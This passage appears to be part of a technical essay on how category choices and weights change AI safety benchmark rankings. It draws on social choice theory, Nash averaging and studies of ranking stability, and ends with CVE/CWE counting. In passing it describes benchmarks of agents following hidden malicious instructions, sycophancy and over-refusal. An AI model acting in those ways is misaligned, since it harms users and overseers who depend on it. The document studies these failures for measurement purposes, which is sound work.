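Promptfoo suggests blocking the release of any system that scores above 7.0. Splitting a category into identical parts has almost no effect on that decision, because the additions begin only when a vulnerability reaches 7.0 by itself. Testing more types of vulnerability can still push a system over the limit, since the worst of fifty results is likely to be worse than the worst of ten.

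## What social choice theory shows about combining categories

The methods described so far all combine numbers, so someone has to decide how to weigh failures in one category against failures in another. An analyst could try to avoid that decision by using only the order of the models within each category. Each category then acts like a voter and each model like a candidate. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, shows that this approach has its own problems.

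### A cycle among three models

Suppose three models have these failure rates.

| Category | Model A | Model B | Model C | Order, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 10% | 20% | 60% | A, B, C |
| Malware | 30% | 10% | 20% | B, C, A |
| Privacy | 20% | 45% | 10% | C, A, B |
| Average | 20% | 25% | 30% | A, B, C |

Three models can be ranked so that A is safer than B in two of three categories, B is safer than C in two, and C is safer than A in two. If each category counts as one vote, majority voting between pairs of models produces a cycle, so no model ranks first. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785.

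Cycles also occur in benchmark data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studied language models' results on exam questions in 57 subjects, treating metrics such as accuracy, response time and output length as voters. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two metrics to one. A search over sets of three metrics found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

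### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other voting rule fully avoids the problem. Suppose a rule takes one ranking of the models from each category and returns an overall ranking. The first four conditions below are adapted to models and categories from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, and the fifth requires the result to be a proper ranking.

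- Unrestricted domain: the rule can handle any combination of category rankings.
- Weak Pareto: a model that is safer than another in every category ranks above it overall.
- Non-dictatorship: no single category always decides the overall order.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two models depends only on how the categories order those two.
- Ordering: the overall ranking is complete and has no cycles.

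With at least three models and two categories, no rule can meet all five conditions. Majority voting fails the last one because it can produce cycles. Many benchmarks instead use the mean win rate, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins across all tasks. It never produces a cycle, but it violates independence.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks. Four tasks rank the models A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. If a model gets a win each time it ranks above another model on a task, A and B tie with ten wins each. A fourth model, D, is then added, placed between B and C in the first seven tasks and last in the other two. B beats D nine times and A beats it only six times, so B now leads by 19 wins to 16, even though the order of A, B and C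 within each task hasn't changed. (The paper prints 17 for A, but B leads either way.)

Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect when they used average ranks on their data. On world history, adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found such flips in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Voting doesn't remove the taxonomy's influence either. In the 2024 garak results, LLaMA beats GPT-4o in three of the four categories, so it wins if each category has one vote. If a designer split the context and continuation category into four with the same failure rates, GPT-4o would win by four votes to three. Under averaging, GPT-4o needed a split into five to win. If votes were proportional to the number of prompts in each category, context and continuation would have 72% of the votes and decide every comparison by itself.

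### What averaging assumes

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. An average of failure rates also uses the size of each gap between models, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Ranking models by their averages can't produce a cycle, and adding a third model never changes the gap between the first two.

Averaging assumes that a percentage point of failure matters equally in every category. In the table of three models, C does 10 points better than A on both malware and privacy, but A has the better average because it does 50 points better on jailbreaks. That result is reasonable if the three rates estimate equally important risks, but hard to defend if the jailbreak gap is large only because those prompts happen to be good at separating these models.

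Averaging requires only that differences between models be comparable across categories. If every model's malware rate rose by 5 points, all the averages would rise equally and the order of the models would stay the same. Stretching or shrinking the gaps between models in one category can change that order. Suppose a tester doubles the number of jailbreak prompts by adding ones that no model fails. The jailbreak rates halve to 5%, 10% and 30%, B's average becomes 21.7% and C's becomes 20.0%. C overtakes B, although the order of the models within each category is unchanged.

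### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt measured how much such changes could alter model rankings on real benchmarks. Replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones shrinks the gaps between models, as the extra jailbreak prompts do, which has the same effect as giving the task less weight. They searched for the mixture of noise across tasks that would change the overall ranking most. They call the resulting change sensitivity, and report it both as the share of model pairs whose order reverses and as the largest change in any model's rank, as a fraction of the largest change possible.

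Their measure of diversity is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. With n tasks and m models,

diversity = 1 − 12Σ/(n²(m³ − m)),

where Σ adds up the squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total rank. Diversity is 0 if every task gives the same order and close to 1 if the orders look random.

They tested seven benchmarks that average scores, mostly of language ability. The table converts their largest moves into places for three of the seven.

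| Benchmark | Models | Diversity | Pairs reversed | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |
| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
| OpenLLM | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |

Across the benchmarks, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of pairs reversed and 0.77 with the largest move. This is expected because weights matter only where the order of models differs between categories. A safety taxonomy that covers unrelated kinds of failure is diverse by design, so its overall ranking will tend to depend heavily on its weights.

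However, these are worst cases from a search that could remove 99% or more of a task's influence, and few designers would choose weights that extreme. When every task kept at least half its influence, the worst mixture for OpenLLM still reversed the order of 13% of model pairs and moved one model about 45 places. These figures also come from a deliberate search, but they are a much better guide to what an ordinary disagreement about weights could do.

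Zhang and Hardt also tested eleven benchmarks that use win rates. They ranked the top fifth of the models in each benchmark, then added weaker ones. In more than half of the benchmarks, some choice of weaker models moved a top model by at least half the length of the original top-fifth list. For the seven image-generator benchmarks, which had 26 models each, that means a move of two places among the top five.

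### Eight voting rules on existing benchmarks

If no voting rule is perfect, the choice of rule can also change how the models rank. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) collects eight voting rules.

| Rule | Which model wins |
|---|---|
| Plurality | The one with the most first places |
| Borda | The one with the most points, where each task gives a point for every model beaten |
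| Dowdall | The one with the most points, where first place earns 1, second 1/2, third 1/3 and so on |
| Threshold | The one with the fewest last places |
| Baldwin | The last one left after repeatedly removing the lowest Borda score |
| Condorcet | The one that beats every other model head to head, if there is one |
| Copeland | The one with the most head-to-head wins minus losses |
| Minimax | The one whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest |

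Vote'n'Rank re-ranked 30 systems on GLUE and 22 on SuperGLUE with five of its rules, leaving out Threshold, Baldwin and Condorcet. On GLUE, all five rules chose the same top system as the ordinary average, but the rankings differed a good deal lower down. The human baseline, which was 15th by average score, came second under Plurality and Dowdall because people had the best results on several tasks. On SuperGLUE, three of the five rules ranked the human baseline first, in place of the system with the highest average.

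Rofin and colleagues also started with two random systems and added the others one by one, counting how often a new system changed the order of the first two. On GLUE this happened about three times per run under Copeland and Minimax, five under Plurality, eight under Borda and nine under Dowdall. It never happened when systems were ranked by their average scores. Minimax was stable partly because it left 21 of the 30 systems tied.

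Changing the task weights mattered at least as much as changing the rule. Rofin and colleagues found that 10 of the 22 SuperGLUE systems could each go undefeated in head-to-head comparisons under some choice of weights. The way they combined groups of tasks also changed the winner when they used the Borda rule to compare seven small language models on performance, efficiency and fairness. DistilBERT won when each group's tasks shared a fixed weight, but ALBERT won when the rule was applied within each group first and then to the group rankings. DeBERTa had the best average performance.

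### When rankings can be combined consistently

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must work for every possible set of rankings, but real metrics may never produce the sets that cause problems. Gordienko and colleagues looked at three patterns in rankings under which majority voting avoids cycles and satisfies Arrow's other conditions. Two of the three need an odd number of voters.

- Single-peaked: the models fit on a line so that each metric has one favourite point and ranks models lower as they get further from it on either side. If the line runs from small models to large ones, speed might peak at the small end and accuracy near the large end.
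- Group-separable: any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and every metric places one group entirely above the other, though metrics can disagree about which.
- Distance-restricted: any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The tests covered 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, or 3,486 combinations. The single-peaked pattern held in all 57 subjects for 40.9% of the combinations, the group-separable pattern for 34.7% and the distance-restricted pattern for 13.2%. At least one of the three held in all subjects for 46.5%. Majority voting often works even without these patterns. It gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of individual cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings.

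Those figures are probably too optimistic for safety categories. Four of the six metrics checked the same answers in slightly different ways, so they naturally agreed. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the single-peaked pattern held in only 39.8% of individual cases, and majority voting was consistent in 80.8%. In OpenML, a separate collection of 80 datasets, only four datasets satisfied any of the three patterns, although 40 still gave a consistent ranking.

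An evaluator can run the same test on safety categories before publishing a ranking. If there is a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats all the others and, if there is none, reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) go further and leave two candidates unranked whenever the criteria disagree about which is better.

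### Relative scores bring in other models

Averages avoid the influence of other models only when the rates themselves go into the average. Dividing by the spread of a reference set, as garak does for its Z-scores, lets those models back in. Suppose model A passes 90% of one probe and 50% of another, while model B passes 80% and 65%. The reference averages cancel when we subtract one model's total from the other's, leaving

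Z(A) − Z(B) = (90 − 80)/s₁ + (50 − 65)/s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the reference models on the two probes.

| Standard deviations | First probe | Second probe | Difference | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 20 points | +2.00 | −0.75 | +1.25 | A |
| 20 and 5 points | +0.50 | −3.00 | −2.50 | B |

Summing Z-scores gives each probe a weight inversely proportional to its standard deviation. The first probe therefore has 80% of the weight in the top row and 20% in the bottom row. Z-scores replace the assumption that a percentage point means the same thing on every probe with the assumption that a gap matters more when the reference models resemble each other. There is no obvious reason why a jailbreak should do less harm because models vary widely in resisting it.

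### Ignoring duplicates

If splitting a category increases its weight, a natural remedy is a method that gives the same result however many copies of a category there are. Voting theory has a related principle, independence of clones, but it protects against duplicate models rather than duplicate categories. Under this principle, which Nicolaus Tideman named in 1987, adding a near-copy of a candidate shouldn't affect how the other candidates fare. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compares nine voting methods, three of which have this property. When these methods are used to compare models, each model is treated as a candidate and each category as a voter. Two voters with identical opinions still have two votes, so a duplicated category would keep its extra weight.

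Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed a method called Nash averaging that ignores copies of models and of tasks. It treats the table of results as a game between two players. Applied to failure rates, it works as follows:

1. One player chooses a mix of models and tries to keep the failure rate low. The other chooses a mix of categories and tries to make it high.
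2. The analyst finds an equilibrium, a pair of mixes from which neither player can gain by changing alone.
3. If there are several equilibria, the analyst takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
4. Each model's score is its average failure rate under the equilibrium mix of categories.

The score is still S(m) = Σ w(c) · f(m,c), but the weights now come from the game. They maximize the lowest score among the models.

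Suppose model A fails 10% of jailbreaks and 50% of malware requests, and model B fails 40% and 30%. If jailbreaks have weight w and malware requests have weight 1 − w, the two models score the same when 10w + 50(1 − w) = 40w + 30(1 − w), which gives w = 0.4 and a score of 34%. At any other weight, one model scores below 34%, and the model player does better by choosing it. The table shows what happens when the evaluation changes.

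| Evaluation | Nash weights (jailbreak, malware) | Equal average: A, B | Nash average: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, two categories | 40%, 60% | 30.0%, 35.0% | 34%, 34% |
| Malware category included twice | 40%, 60% | 36.7%, 33.3% | 34%, 34% |
| Model D added (fails 30% and 20%) | 60%, 40% | 30.0%, 35.0% | 26%, 36% |
| Model E added instead (fails 5% and 45%) | 30%, 70% | 30.0%, 35.0% | 38%, 33% |

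Duplicating the malware category reverses the ranking by equal average but doesn't change the Nash average, because the game divides malware's 60% weight between the two copies. Adding a model doesn't change the equal averages, but the Nash average ranks A ahead of B if D is added and behind B if E is added. Nash averaging removes the dependence on copied categories by making the weights depend on which other models are in the evaluation.

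Lanctot and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real results. For eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games, Nash averaging put all its weight on four games and produced a four-way tie for first. Adding a human player and a program that moves at random changed three of the four weighted games and one of the four winners. On AgentBench, which tests language models as agents, Nash averaging gave weight to only two of eight tasks. It put 86.5% on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 was not the best model, so GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

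Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge some of these drawbacks. They note that the equilibrium can jump after a tiny change in the data, and that the method takes control away from the user, who may have good reason to disagree with its weights.

Real attackers look for weaknesses, and one who knows which model it is targeting can attack that model's worst category (a 50% failure rate for A and 40% for B). A worst-category score doesn't require finding an equilibrium, and it describes this threat better than the game does, because the game's attacker has to pick a mix of categories without knowing which model it will face.

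*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to games with more than two players. In its version for language models, two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task. The first two each want their own model to do better than the other's, and the third wants a task on which the two models perform very differently. The algorithm considers joint plans for all three players and calculates how much a player would gain by abandoning the plan for one fixed choice. It finds a plan that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible, records that gain as the rating of the choices that reach it, and repeats the process for the remaining choices.

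On LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place, each strong on a different task. Marris and colleagues consider a tie correct when no model is best at every task. A model that was best at every task would still rank first. But a four-way tie gives little help to a buyer who knows which tasks matter.

The guarantee also covers only exact copies, whereas the subcategories in a safety taxonomy are usually similar but not identical. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports encouraging results for a related method, equilibrium ranking. Adding redundant prompts chosen to hurt the top model lowered its place in a conventional ranking but did not change the equilibrium ranking. When the added prompts were near-copies, the equilibrium ranking worsened only gradually.

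Lanctot and colleagues reject invariance to copied tasks for a more basic reason, which is that it leaves no way to make a task count for more. Repeating a category is a crude way to give it more weight, but if repetition has no effect on the scores, neither does a deliberate decision to count self-harm twice as much as spam. This seems a serious drawback for safety scores. An evaluator who suspects that two categories measure the same thing can merge them or divide one weight between them, and readers can check that decision more easily than the solution to a game.

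## How much safety rankings move in practice

The reversals described so far come from a few tables of results and some invented examples, so they don't show how far rankings usually move. Several studies from 2026 measure this directly, but most change the prompts, the judge or the whole benchmark, and very few change only the categories.

### Five prompt sets and five scorers

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined five benchmarks that all draw their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI companies. It separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer, which is the judge model together with its instructions, scale and threshold. It tested 13 open models: four standard chat models, six versions that other developers had trained further, and three altered to stop them refusing. Each model answered every prompt from all five benchmarks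 once, and all five scorers judged each answer.

The scorers apply very different standards. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of answers as unsafe, because it counts almost any answer as a failure. The JailbreakBench scorer, which looks for specific harmful details, marked about 12% of the same answers as unsafe.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much a model's unsafe rate varied when they changed either the scorer or the prompts and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompts. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, but they call the result only suggestive because the sample is small.

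A scorer can be harsher on every model without changing their order, so the paper also compared ranks. It left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which barely distinguishes between models, and kept the other 20 combinations. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the three altered models were always among the four least safe. WiroAI-Finance, a model trained further on finance, ranged across nine positions. Two other models with specialised training, one in medicine and one in finance, each ranged across six.

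This experiment shows that a model much safer or much less safe than the rest keeps its rank, while models in the middle can move a long way. It doesn't isolate the taxonomy's effect, because changing the scorer changes the verdicts on the same responses, and changing the prompts changes both the responses and the verdicts.

### Do benchmarks agree about a category?

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also tested whether a category such as privacy ranks models the same way in different benchmarks. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For each category, they calculated its average correlation with the same category in other benchmarks and its average correlation with the other categories in its own benchmark. If "privacy" is a distinct property that all the benchmarks measure, the first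 average should be higher.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
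| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four categories pass the test, all by small margins, but privacy fails badly. A model's privacy rank on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its privacy rank on another, and a much better predictor of its ranks on unrelated subjects within the same benchmark. Two reports could therefore disagree about which model protects privacy better even if both tested the same models carefully.

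Some of the disagreement comes from borderline answers. When a prompt asks how surveillance cameras could be used to obtain private information, some scorers penalise any substantive explanation and others penalise only step-by-step help. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also matched the categories by their labels alone, so the prompts under "privacy" may cover different subjects. The low correlation therefore combines the effects of the category's definition, the prompts and the judge, as the four scanners' "jailbreak" results did.

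Within one benchmark, different categories rank the models fairly similarly, with average correlations between 0.66 and 0.84 (right-hand column). Moving weight from one category to another would therefore mostly reorder models whose scores are already close. These correlations are probably higher than they would be for a typical set of models, because this set includes models altered to stop refusing, which are likely to fail in every category.

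### Rankings from different benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model ran by itself and inside each of three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times to complete one task. The study scored 60,112 responses.

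Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient, which estimates how much of the variation in the models' average scores reflects lasting differences between the models rather than the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds. A coefficient of 1 would mean the ranking should hold on a new set of benchmarks. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the average could be nearly useless or quite reliable. The calculation used only the five models with complete data, and three alternative analyses gave 0.58, 0.37 and 0.00.

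The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the variance, the largest share, meaning that models did relatively well on some benchmarks and relatively badly on others. Gringras estimates that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the coefficient only to 0.51. But the four benchmarks differ in their prompts and scoring rules as well as their subjects. On sycophancy, the answer format alone changed the leader. GPT-5.2 scored best on multiple-choice questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored best when the same questions were open-ended.

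One comparison in the study does depend purely on which categories are included. Without a scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro has the highest overall score, with 89.6% safe responses against 85.2% for Opus. But Gringras had no valid sycophancy results for Gemini, so its score covers three benchmarks and Opus's covers four. Sycophancy was by far the hardest of the four, and no model scored above 49% on it. To reach 85.2% overall, Opus must have scored at least about 93% on the three benchmarks it shares with Gemini, so it is ahead on the tests both models took. Gringras states that the data are missing, but a reader who copied only the overall scores would get the order wrong.

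*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents and found even less agreement. AgentHarm measures whether a model carries out harmful tasks for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in data it reads, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules under pressure to meet a target. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had two of the lowest failure rates on AgentHarm, at 4% and 6%, but failed every time on AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 had the highest failure rate on AgentHarm, at 74%, and the lowest on AgentDojo, at 40%.

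Li and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. They report 0.10 for the 11 models with complete data. Recalculating W from their published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19, which is still no better than chance. InjecAgent contributes almost nothing to this result, because ten of the 11 models never failed on it.

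The same study also contains some evidence that rankings are stable. AgentDojo sets its attacks in several workplaces, such as a bank and a travel agency. Li and colleagues compared the rankings from different workplaces using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was between 0.76 and 0.92 for the four workplaces with enough data. Reweighting these workplaces would therefore change the ranking little, just as weighting the five domains in MCP-SafetyBench equally did not reverse the order of any two models. Reweighting types of risk could change the ranking much more.

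The choice of benchmark for a category can matter as much as the category's weight. In a taxonomy with three equally weighted categories (misuse, prompt injection and misalignment), Qwen 3.5 Plus ranks as the safest of the 11 models and Opus ranks fourth if AgentDojo is the prompt injection benchmark. If InjecAgent is used instead, Opus ranks first and Qwen 3.5 Plus ranks fifth.

A pattern of disagreement between benchmarks can be an accident of a small sample. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared AgentHarm with R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions. Across seven models, those that did better on one benchmark tended to do worse on the other (Spearman's ρ = −0.64), but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a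 correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Even the result for 18 models is unsteady, since leaving out one developer's models moves it to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer. Gringras's five models and Li and colleagues' 11 are also small samples, so their exact coefficients deserve little weight.

### Evidence for stability

Scores can change a lot while the ranking barely moves. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged those responses under 12 sets of instructions that differed in wording but defined harm the same way. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the wording.

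But the average τ between the rankings was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.96. Six models make 15 pairs, so the rankings from two sets of instructions differed on fewer than one pair on average. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under all 12 sets, and MiniMax M2 was always the safest or tied for safest. The order of models in the middle, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, was much less certain. When Zhang also varied the judge model, the average τ fell to 0.74, which means the rankings differed on about two of the 15 pairs.

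This study holds the responses fixed but changes the verdicts, so it measures the effect of the judge rather than the taxonomy. But the taxonomy influences the size of that effect, because a category's weight determines how much unreliable verdicts in that category change the total. Averaged over the six models, the harmful rate varied by about 12 points across the 12 sets of instructions, and copyright accounts for about 10 of those points. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench's requests, and its rate varied by 39.6 points, while no other category's varied by more than 5.4. If HarmBench's seven subject categories had equal weights, copyright would contribute less than 6 points.

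Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that rankings within a single benchmark also survive a change in the weights of the questions. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It estimates an ability for each test-taker, here a language model, and two properties of each question. One is its difficulty, and the other is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. In the version that Spagliardi and colleagues used, the chance that model m responds safely to question j is

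P(m,j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(j) · [θ(m) − b(j)])),

where θ(m) is the model's ability, b(j) is the question's difficulty and a(j) is its discrimination. Once the questions' properties are known, a model's estimated ability depends only on the sum of a(j) over the questions it handled safely. Ranking by ability therefore amounts to reweighting the questions by discrimination while leaving every verdict alone. On all six benchmarks they studied, the correlation between this ranking and the ordinary one was at least 0.97.

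They also found that a few well-chosen questions could rank ten new models almost as well as the full benchmark, with a correlation above 0.90. On AIR-Bench this took about 0.1% of the questions, or roughly six. Six questions can't cover 314 leaf categories, so the models they tested must differ mainly in how readily they refuse harmful requests in general. This means AIR-Bench's uneven leaf counts probably have little effect on the overall order of such a varied set of models. Models with similar scores could still change places, even with a correlation of 0.90.

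### Three factors behind eight benchmarks

The largest analysis of this kind, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), estimated the abilities of up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. The study, supported by the UK AI Security Institute, then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores. Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of underlying dimensions that could explain why results on different tests rise and fall together.

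One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They settled on three:

- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third set of harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful, belongs to the same factor with the sign reversed.
- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and Do Not Answer.
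- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and a benchmark of health questions.

The factors show when a category's weight matters. Suppose that each model's result in a category is roughly a baseline plus the model's position on each factor k, written t(m,k), multiplied by the category's loading on that factor, l(c,k). The difference between two models' overall scores is then approximately

S(A) − S(B) ≈ Σ L(k) · [t(A,k) − t(B,k)], where L(k) = Σ w(c) · l(c,k).

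The first sum runs over the three factors and the second over the categories. The category weights affect the comparison only through the three totals L(k). Moving weight from HarmBench to SORRY-Bench, whose abilities have a correlation of 0.89, barely changes those totals, and so barely changes the ranking. Moving it to TruthfulQA instead changes the totals considerably.

Suppose model A fails 10% of the tests on each refusal benchmark and 40% on each truthfulness benchmark, while model B fails 25% and 20%. With three refusal benchmarks and two truthfulness benchmarks, all equally weighted, A's average failure rate is 22% and B's is 23%, so A ranks first. If the designer drops one refusal benchmark, A's average rises to 25% and B's falls to 22.5%, so B ranks first. The ranking depends on the weights because A does better on refusal and B does better on truthfulness. A model that failed 8%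 of the refusal tests and 15% of the truthfulness tests would rank above both under any weighting.

Models' safety profiles often differ because of over-refusal. Results on OR-Bench-Hard have correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with those on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, because refusing more requests worsens a model's results on OR-Bench-Hard but improves them on the other two. If a taxonomy includes both kinds of test, few models will dominate, and setting the tests' relative weight means choosing what the score should reward. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues object to unweighted averages partly because averaging hides this trade-off and partly because it gives extra weight to behaviours that several similar benchmarks measure.

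Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list five of the eight benchmarks as tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, yet the five are spread over all three factors. A taxonomy based on purpose would therefore put benchmarks in one category that the results split into three. The third factor may partly reflect the scoring method, because AdvBench and the health benchmark are the only two of the eight scored by searching responses for particular strings of text. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their data don't clearly show whether there are two factors or three. The set also has no agent benchmarks, which might add more factors.

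### Changing only the categories

Few studies seem to vary only the taxonomy while keeping the responses and verdicts fixed. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with an audit of HELM Safety's stored HarmBench results for 81 models. HarmBench sorts its requests by form (direct requests, requests with a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text) and by subject (seven categories, one of which is also copyright). Copyright has 25% of the weight when all requests are pooled, 33% when the three forms are weighted equally, and 14% when the seven subjects are.

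Stewart and colleagues asked whether a single score could represent all the results, but they didn't compare rankings under these schemes. In one test, they matched OpenAI and Anthropic models by overall ability and found 13 requests that one company's models still passed more often than the other's. When they matched the models separately within each of the three forms, only one remained. We'd expect this if models reach the same total with different mixes of strengths, but matching on fewer requests can also hide real differences between the companies. They had only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models.

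They also estimated a separate ability for each form. Abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, but ability on copyright requests correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest this is because reproducing a protected text depends largely on whether the model has memorised it. Of the choices in HarmBench's taxonomy, the weight given to copyright is therefore the most likely to change a ranking. This is consistent with the finding that one ability per model reproduces HarmBench's ranking, because a single scale can put models in nearly the right order and still predict their individual responses poorly.

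A few benchmarks report what happens when they change the weights in their own scores, and the effects are modest:

- *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) tried three other sets of weights for the parts of its privacy score. The average correlation with the original ranking was 0.983 for two of them. It was 0.933 for the third, which emphasised leaks through free text and changed the top three models on the public test set.
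- *BankerToolBench* (2026) tests financial work, not safety. Tripling the weight of one category at a time left τ at 0.944 or above, and no model moved more than one place.

Weighting four AIR-Bench categories by real-world frequency had a similar effect, reversing 10 of 190 pairs.

The scores Wang and colleagues published for 18 models allow the same check on benchmarks whose results agree much less with each other. The table ranks some of the models by their average score on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, using balanced accuracy for R-Judge, which gives safe and unsafe records equal weight. Each of the last three columns counts one benchmark twice, as would happen if a designer split it into two categories with identical results.

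| Model | All equal | R-Judge twice | InjecAgent twice | AgentHarm twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 9 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Correlation with equal weights, all 18 models | | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Nova Lite and o3-mini keep the top two places in every column because both do well on all three benchmarks. Claude 3 Haiku moves by up to eight places. It has the second-best score of the 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst on R-Judge, so its rank depends heavily on how many categories each of those two benchmarks gets.

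## Evidence from CVE counts and CWE rankings

People have been counting and sorting software security flaws for much longer than AI failures. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. Analysts count the listed flaws to rank the most dangerous kinds, and journalists and security companies have used the counts to compare products. Both types of ranking have changed because of how people counted, without any change in the software.

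### From a CVE record to the Top 25

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers, often the company or project that makes the software. It publishes a record describing the flaw. The CNA can also map the record to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities, or analysts working for the US government, including those at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), can do so later. *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights*, published by MITRE, the non-profit that maintains CVE and CWE, reports that CNAs supplied a mapping for 67% of the records behind the 2025 ranking, up from 53% a year earlier.

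CWE is a hierarchy whose four main levels, from broadest to most specific, are pillars, classes, bases and variants. The pillar for improper access control contains the class CWE-269 (improper privilege management), which contains bases such as CWE-250 (execution with unnecessary privileges). One analyst could therefore map a flaw to CWE-269 and another map it to CWE-250, and both would be right. MITRE recommends bases and variants because they are more specific about what went wrong, and marks many of the broader entries as "Discouraged".

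Every year MITRE ranks the weaknesses and publishes the first 25. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* scores each weakness c by multiplying frequency by severity:

Score(c) = 100 × Fr(c) × Sv(c)

Fr(c) = (n(c) − n_min) / (n_max − n_min)

Sv(c) = (v(c) − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

Here n(c) is the number of times records map to the weakness, and v(c) is the average severity of those records on the 0-to-10 CVSS scale. The minimums and maximums come from the whole dataset, so both factors run from 0 to 1.

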